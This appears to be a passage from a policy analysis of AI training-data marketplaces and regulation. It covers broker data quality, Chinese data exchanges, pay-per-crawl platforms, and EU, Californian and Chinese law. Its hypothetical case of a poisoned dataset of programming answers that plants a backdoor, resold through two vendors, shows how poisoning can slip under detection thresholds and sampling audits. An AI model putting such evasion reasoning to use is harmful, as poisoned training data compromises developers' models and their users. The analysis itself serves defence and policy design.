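*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) reports three field tests covering more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. One test compared brokers' profiles with what the same people had told a survey panel. One broker got the gender right for only 27.5% of the 1,396 people it had profiled, while random guessing would get about half right. Quality varied greatly between brokers.

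According to a summary of the research in the online notes *Frontier Papers*, the brokers correctly identified members of a target group 24.4% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for choosing people at random. In an advertising campaign, 59% of the adverts reached the intended audience. But the campaign relied on the advertising platforms' own software, so this result can't be attributed to the brokers alone.

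Other tests also found many errors. When 183 US volunteers checked profiles that brokers had supplied to Facebook, at least 40% of the attributes were not at all accurate. In a test of adverts aimed at people who buy computer systems for companies, data that a publisher could collect from its own readers worked better than the audiences that brokers had specially designed. This is some evidence for buying data from close to where it was collected.

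*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) also found, in five field tests with 15 brokers, that brokers were more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and more likely to get them right. A company that tested a broker's data on its own well-paid staff would therefore overestimate how complete and accurate the data was.

These error rates don't apply to AI training data, because guessing someone's age from their browsing is different from writing and labelling a programming answer. But they are evidence that brokers can keep selling poor data even when a buyer could expose it with a survey. Advertisers mostly see whether sales rise, which depends on many other things. An AI developer has a similar problem when it judges a dataset by the performance of a model that was also trained on many other datasets.

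### China's data exchanges

China has tried to move data trading onto official exchanges, starting with one in Guiyang in 2015. The Shanghai Data Exchange opened in November 2021. After a product passes legal review by a law firm and then by the exchange, the exchange registers it and issues a certificate with a unique code.

A certificate can help settle who registered a product first and what they claimed about it. If a supplier later delivers something different, the buyer has an official description to compare it with. But the reviews cover only legal compliance, so a dataset with 30% of its labels wrong can still get a certificate.

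Companies may also want certificates for reasons unrelated to selling data. Under rules Shenzhen introduced in 2023, a registration certificate can support a loan application or a company's accounts. Since January 2024, Chinese accounting rules have let companies record some data as assets. A company might therefore register data it never intends to sell, so the number of certificates is a poor measure of how much data is traded.

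Most data trade in China still takes place outside the exchanges. The National Data Administration estimated that data transactions in 2024 were worth more than 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion), of which more than 30 billion yuan was traded or registered on the exchanges. That is about 19%, close to the U.S.-China Commission's figure of about 20%. The administration also estimated that the total had grown by more than 30% in a year and that the value traded or registered on the exchanges had doubled, which implies that their share was roughly 12% in 2023.

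The exchanges' actual share is probably smaller than 19%, because that figure includes registered trades in which the seller delivered the data directly. The official figures also cover all data products, including credit checks and business records, with no separate figure for AI training data.

### Paying at the publisher's own site

Some newer platforms sell access to web pages instead of finished datasets. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began a private test of a system called Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. It works as follows:

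1. A crawler, the program that collects pages for an AI company, requests a page and signs the request so that Cloudflare can identify it.
2. If the publisher charges for access, Cloudflare replies with a price instead of the page.
3. The crawler repeats its request and agrees to pay.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the publisher.

Cloudflare expanded into finished data in January 2026 by buying Human Native, a British marketplace that connects publishers with AI developers. The following month, Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set their terms and AI companies pay based on how much they use. Early participants included the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Vox Media. Microsoft designed the marketplace mainly for grounding, in which a model retrieves current articles to answer a question, so much of the content sold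 there may never become training data.

Other projects do not use a central marketplace. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that reached version 1.0 in December 2025, lets a website publish licensing terms that crawlers can read. A publisher can, for example, allow search engines to use its pages but require payment for AI training.

When a developer collects a page from the publisher's own site, the encrypted connection confirms that the page came from whoever controls that web address, so nobody can have altered it in an intermediate copy. It does not confirm that the controller is still the original publisher. An attacker who bought an expired domain could open an account with a platform and charge developers for pages they had poisoned. The platform could make this harder by suspending payments when a site's ownership and bank account both change.

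A page from a known source can also be inaccurate. A newspaper may correct an article the day after a developer pays to crawl it, and a forum can sell posts without knowing that chatbots wrote some of them. The developer should at least record each page's hash and when it fetched the page, so that it can look for later corrections.

Paying publishers by the page could even attract worse data. Suppose a website spends $100 to generate 100,000 articles with a language model, at a tenth of a cent each, and charges crawlers one cent per page. A single crawler that collects them all pays $1,000. Payment by use, as in Microsoft's marketplace, gives publishers less reason to do this, because pages that no one consults earn nothing.

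### How much training data meets an intermediary

Only some kinds of training data reliably pass through a marketplace, even under a broad definition that includes free repositories.

| Kind of data | Usual route to the developer | Does it pass through a marketplace? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The developer's own crawler, or a public archive | Only if the developer downloads a compiled dataset or pays an access platform |
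| Licensed news, books and images | A direct contract or a licensing platform | Sometimes |
| Commissioned answers and ratings | Labelling companies, data vendors or the developer's own staff | Usually |
| Users' conversations | The developer's own product | No |
| Synthetic data made in-house | The developer's own models | No |

Web pages make up most of the training text for the few large models whose makers have published a breakdown. OpenAI collected about 499 billion tokens for its 2020 model GPT-3, and 82% of them came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In 2024, Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation found that at least 30 of 47 language models had used some version of the archive. Common Crawl is therefore a major control point, although it collects pages itself and has no sellers to vet or payments to withhold.

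Commissioned data are tiny by comparison. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens from public sources, then fine-tuned it on data that included over 10 million human-annotated examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens, together they would equal about 0.07% of the public text. But fine-tuning strongly affects how a model responds to users, so a labelling company could influence a model's behaviour far more than its share of the tokens suggests.

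Developers are also generating more of their own training data. Microsoft reported in 2024 that synthetic data made up 40% of the training mix for its small model Phi-4, and that another 15% was web text rewritten by models. Only 10% came from what it called acquired sources, such as academic papers and books, and Microsoft did not separate the sources it had paid for from the rest. That same year, Nvidia reported that more than 98% of the data it used to align its Nemotron-4 340B model was synthetic, and that people annotated only about 20,000 examples. A marketplace could have checked those 20,000 examples, but not the synthetic data that Nvidia generated itself.

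These breakdowns are old, and they come from companies that chose to publish them. The leading laboratories rarely disclose how much of their data is crawled, bought or generated, let alone which intermediaries supplied it. Deal announcements give prices more often than quantities, and labelling companies' revenue includes services as well as data. So the overall share of training data that comes through intermediaries is unknown, whether measured by tokens, spending or influence on the finished model.

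## Could law make marketplaces check data, and would trade go around them?

Legislators could require developers to disclose who supplied their training data, and require marketplaces to check that data. So far they have placed most duties on developers.

### A proposal to regulate the supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues, who also count Kaggle as a data vendor, proposed five measures in 2024 and revised them in 2025:

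1. People who publish dangerous material hide canary strings in it and register them with a regulator. Developers must exclude any document that contains one.
2. Developers filter harmful content out of their training data, using criteria from government safety agencies. Auditors check that the filters work.
3. Vendors and large developers report their datasets to an outside auditor, including the size, sources and composition.
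4. Vendors and developers protect their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as developers protect trained models.
5. Vendors verify the identity of customers who buy large or sensitive datasets, and keep records of the sales.

Canary strings would come first, then reporting and identity checks. Filtering and security rules would follow only if necessary.

The proposal mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a biological weapon. Its identity checks copy the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, and are meant to stop a dangerous buyer from secretly collecting training data. They would do little to protect the data's integrity, because the buyer of a poisoned dataset is usually the victim.

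Equivalent checks on sellers would help more. A broker could verify who owns a selling company and who controls its bank account. Bans would then be much harder to escape, so they would deter sellers more. Verified identities would also expose some Sybil accounts and give investigators a person to look for.

But an identity check doesn't examine the data. Op4G would have passed one, and it would miss a poisoner among a vendor's contractors unless the vendor had to verify their identities too.

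### What current law requires

The table shows the main rules in the EU, California and China.

| Law | Who has the duty | Does a marketplace have a duty? | Who has to verify the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, data governance | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Not directly | Mostly the provider itself |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | No | Nobody |
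| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | No | Nobody |
| China's Data Security Law | Data intermediaries | Yes | Nobody, though intermediaries must verify identities |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of AI services | No | The provider, partly by sampling |
| EU Data Governance Act | Certain data intermediaries | Yes | Nobody |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal standard for data quality. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, requires datasets for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers must also manage how they collect and label data, and consider where the data came from. A provider will probably pass some of this work to its suppliers through contracts, so labelling companies may have to produce records even though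 Article 10 doesn't mention them.

These duties have not started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A listed system on the market by the December 2027 deadline is exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore train a hiring tool on a badly labelled dataset today, start selling it in early 2027 and never have to meet Article 10.

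Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to HaystackID, the amendments did not change these dates. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement powers in August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery reports. The office can act against a developer that publishes no summary, but a summary can't reveal faults that the developer hasn't found.

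Another part of the AI Act could help labelling companies detect chatbot answers. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Orrick gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before August. If chatbot providers comply and share their detection tools, a labelling company could check submissions for the marks, although paraphrasing may remove them.

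California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists 12 topics for these summaries, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. If a vendor sold a developer chatbot answers without disclosing it, the developer would unknowingly publish the vendor's false account of the data.

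The summaries have revealed little so far. Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's names a specific dataset. Both list broad categories, such as non-public data from partners, so readers can't tell which marketplaces supplied the data. PYMNTS points out that the law doesn't define how detailed a summary must be.

The AI company xAI wants the courts to block AB 2013, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The law remains in force meanwhile. It has no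 penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its general law against unfair competition.

China is the only one of the three that requires data brokers to ask where data came from. Article 33 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires companies that arrange data transactions to have the supplier specify the data's source, verify both parties' identities, and keep records of the checks and the transaction, according to the translation in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). A similar rule for free repositories would have forced the uploader of Kaggle's stroke records to name a source, though Kaggle would not have had to confirm it. The law left open how regulators would examine intermediaries and whether an intermediary would be held responsible for a supplier's violations, according to China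 Briefing's *A Close Reading of China’s Data Security Law* (2021).

Chinese rules on the data itself apply to companies that offer generative AI services. Interim measures from 2023 require them to assess the quality of labelling and check a sample of the labels for accuracy. Three national standards followed in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* describes one that calls for records of each dataset's source, including web addresses and organisation names. Tech Jacks Solutions describes another that covers labellers' qualifications and checks on whether their labels are accurate and consistent.

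The draft of the third standard, published as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires a company to assess each source before collecting from it and to reject any in which more than 5% of the information is "illegal and unhealthy". Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the final version kept the 5% threshold. This limit is a poor defence against poisoning, because a file of 10,000 programming answers with 250 poisoned ones is only 2.5% poisoned. It would pass even if an inspector recognised every poisoned answer and counted it as illegal.

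All three standards are officially recommendations, although regulators can use the third when they register and test AI services. Translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* while Chinese AI companies are competing so intensely.

Since 2023, the EU's Data Governance Act has required services that connect data holders with users to notify a national authority and stay neutral between the parties. The Act leaves out firms that add substantial value to data before licensing it, probably including most labelling companies. Its main anti-fraud rule, like the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, concerns the people seeking access to data, not those supplying it.

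Few companies have joined the scheme. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services* puts the number at 27, when officials had expected 100 to 150, and attributes the shortfall to the burden of registration. A small market may also be part of the reason. The European Commission has proposed making registration voluntary, and Taylor Wessing explains that only registered companies could then use an official label. The campaign group EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label would mean little without enforceable duties. The plan was still under negotiation in June 2026, when parliamentary committees published a draft with new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

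### One poisoned dataset, resold twice

Four other duties could go further than these laws: liability for false statements, mandatory audits, seller registration and a duty to warn buyers. A hypothetical example shows how each would work.

A poisoner sets up a company called Fennick, which lists 10,000 programming answers on an exchange, 250 of them poisoned. Quillmoor Data buys the file for $20,000, mixes it with 90,000 answers of its own, and sells the collection privately to another vendor, Larkspur. Larkspur sells it to four developers. Nine months later, one of them finds a backdoor. The four developers will each have to spend $400,000 on retraining, for a total of $1.6 million.

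**Liability for false statements.** Each seller stated in writing that the data contained no malicious content. If sellers are liable only for deliberate lies, the developers can claim only against Fennick, whose owner has disappeared. If sellers are also liable for honest mistakes, the developers can claim from Larkspur, Larkspur can claim from Quillmoor, and Quillmoor bears the loss. Quillmoor, which dealt with Fennick and had the file before anyone mixed it with other data, would then have a reason to check it.

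Suppose Quillmoor expects 1% of the files it buys to contain a backdoor this costly, and half of those backdoors to come to light. A check that catches half of them would save it an average of $4,000 per file, so the $2,000 inspection in the earlier broker example would be worthwhile. But if Quillmoor has only $200,000 to lose, the same check would save it an average of only $500 per file. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to inspect if insurers charged careless vendors more.

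The developers would still have to prove that this dataset caused the backdoor. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, are unlikely to help them. The rules treat software as a product, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury, not companies for retraining costs.

**Mandatory audits.** An audit before the first sale is much more useful than one before each resale, because mixing dilutes the poison. An auditor has to read about 120 answers from Fennick's file for a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one, but about 1,200 once Quillmoor has mixed the file with its own data. If the auditor recognises only one poisoned answer in five, though, reading 120 answers from Fennick's file gives only about a 45% chance of detecting the poison, and the auditor may miss subtle poison entirely.

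An auditor could also ask to meet Fennick's contractors and watch some of them work. A real vendor could arrange this easily, but a poisoner would have to fake a workforce. Fennick should not choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on sellers for business has a reason to be lenient.

**Seller registration.** If Fennick's owner has to prove who they are, they may give up, because they could be prosecuted for planting a backdoor. A more determined poisoner could pay someone else to register the company. Registration would not stop that poisoner's first sale, but once a developer found the backdoor, the exchange could remove everything else listed under the same owner or bank account. Quillmoor and Larkspur are genuine companies, so registering them would change nothing in this case.

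**A duty to warn buyers.** The duty has to apply to buyers as well as sellers, because the developer that finds the backdoor may prefer to keep quiet about what it trains on. The developer would tell Larkspur, which would warn its other three customers and Quillmoor. Quillmoor would then warn its own customers and the exchange, and the exchange would warn anyone else who had bought from Fennick. If each of these three sellers passes on the warning 80% of the time, the warning has about a 51% chance of reaching Fennick's other customers.

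A public recall list would be more reliable, because everyone could check it directly. It would need a hash for each answer, since the hash of Fennick's original file won't match the hash of Quillmoor's larger collection. The rules would also have to define how much evidence justifies a warning. If little evidence were required, a competitor could ruin an honest vendor with a false report, but waiting for strong evidence would leave developers training on bad data during the investigation.

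A duty to warn is probably the best of the four to start with. It costs little until someone finds a fault, and it covers faults that no inspector could have recognised at the sale. Sellers would have to keep records of their customers, as China's intermediaries already must. A warning comes too late to prevent the first harm, so the duty can't replace an audit of high-risk data.

### Would trade go around the rules?

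Data are easy to copy and hide. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that computing power requires large data centres, while a dataset can travel on a hard drive. If a vendor turns a buyer away, the buyer can get a copy from one of the vendor's other customers.

The objection that trade would go around the checks is much stronger for checks on buyers than for checks on sellers. A terrorist wants to avoid an identity check, but a developer that fears poisoned data wants the seller to pass one. An unofficial copy without records is worth less to that developer, even if it is free. Copying mainly weakens recalls, because nobody knows whom to warn.

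Sellers could also avoid the rules by dealing privately. Most data trade in China bypasses the official exchanges, so rules that covered only exchanges would miss most sales and might push more sales off the exchanges. Legislators can avoid this by putting the duty on the developer, as the EU and California do, or on every sale above a certain size. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell systems in the EU, so a developer can't escape it by buying data abroad.

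Requiring both buyers and sellers to report their deals would make private deals harder to hide. If a seller reports selling a collection to four developers and only three report buying it, an auditor knows which company to question. A buyer and seller could agree not to report a sale, but either could later expose the other.

In-house generation is harder to monitor because, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, developers can generate synthetic data covertly, with no vendor to report the transaction. But a developer that generates its own data knows they are synthetic and doesn't depend on an outside seller with a reason to lie. The data could still contain wrong answers or traits inherited from the generating model, and only a duty on the developer could address those problems.

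### Large brokers and shared mistakes

Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small companies. If a set of rules costs every broker $200,000 a year, a broker with $100 million in revenue pays 0.2% of its revenue, while one with $1 million pays 20%. Smaller brokers may close or sell their businesses to larger rivals.

Hausenloy and colleagues would exempt smaller developers from reporting at first and have governments write standard identity checks to reduce vendors' costs. Similarly, the EU's July amendments extended simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines to certain companies with fewer than 750 employees.

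But exemptions based on size would help a poisoner, who needs only a small sale. Fennick sold one file for $20,000, which would fall below many thresholds. A better compromise would be to apply cheap requirements, such as proof of identity, to every seller, and to base requirements for expensive audits on how the buyer will use the data.

Strict rules could also concentrate trade in one approved exchange, whose mistakes would then reach every buyer. Suppose ten developers each buy the same poisoned dataset and check it independently, with a 60% chance of catching the poison. On average, four of them will train on it, but the chance that all ten do is only about 0.01%. If they instead rely on one exchange that has a 90% chance of catching it, the average falls to one developer, but the chance that all ten train on it rises to 10%.

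The exchange is better on average but worse in the extreme case, and the extreme case matters if the ten developers' models run hospitals or write much of the world's software. Developers could get both benefits by still checking data the exchange has approved. With the same 60% detection rate, the average would fall to 0.4 developers. This works only if their methods differ from the exchange's, because a second run of the same detector will miss the same poisoned data. A law that treated the exchange's approval as proof of compliance would remove much of developers' reason to pay for the second check.
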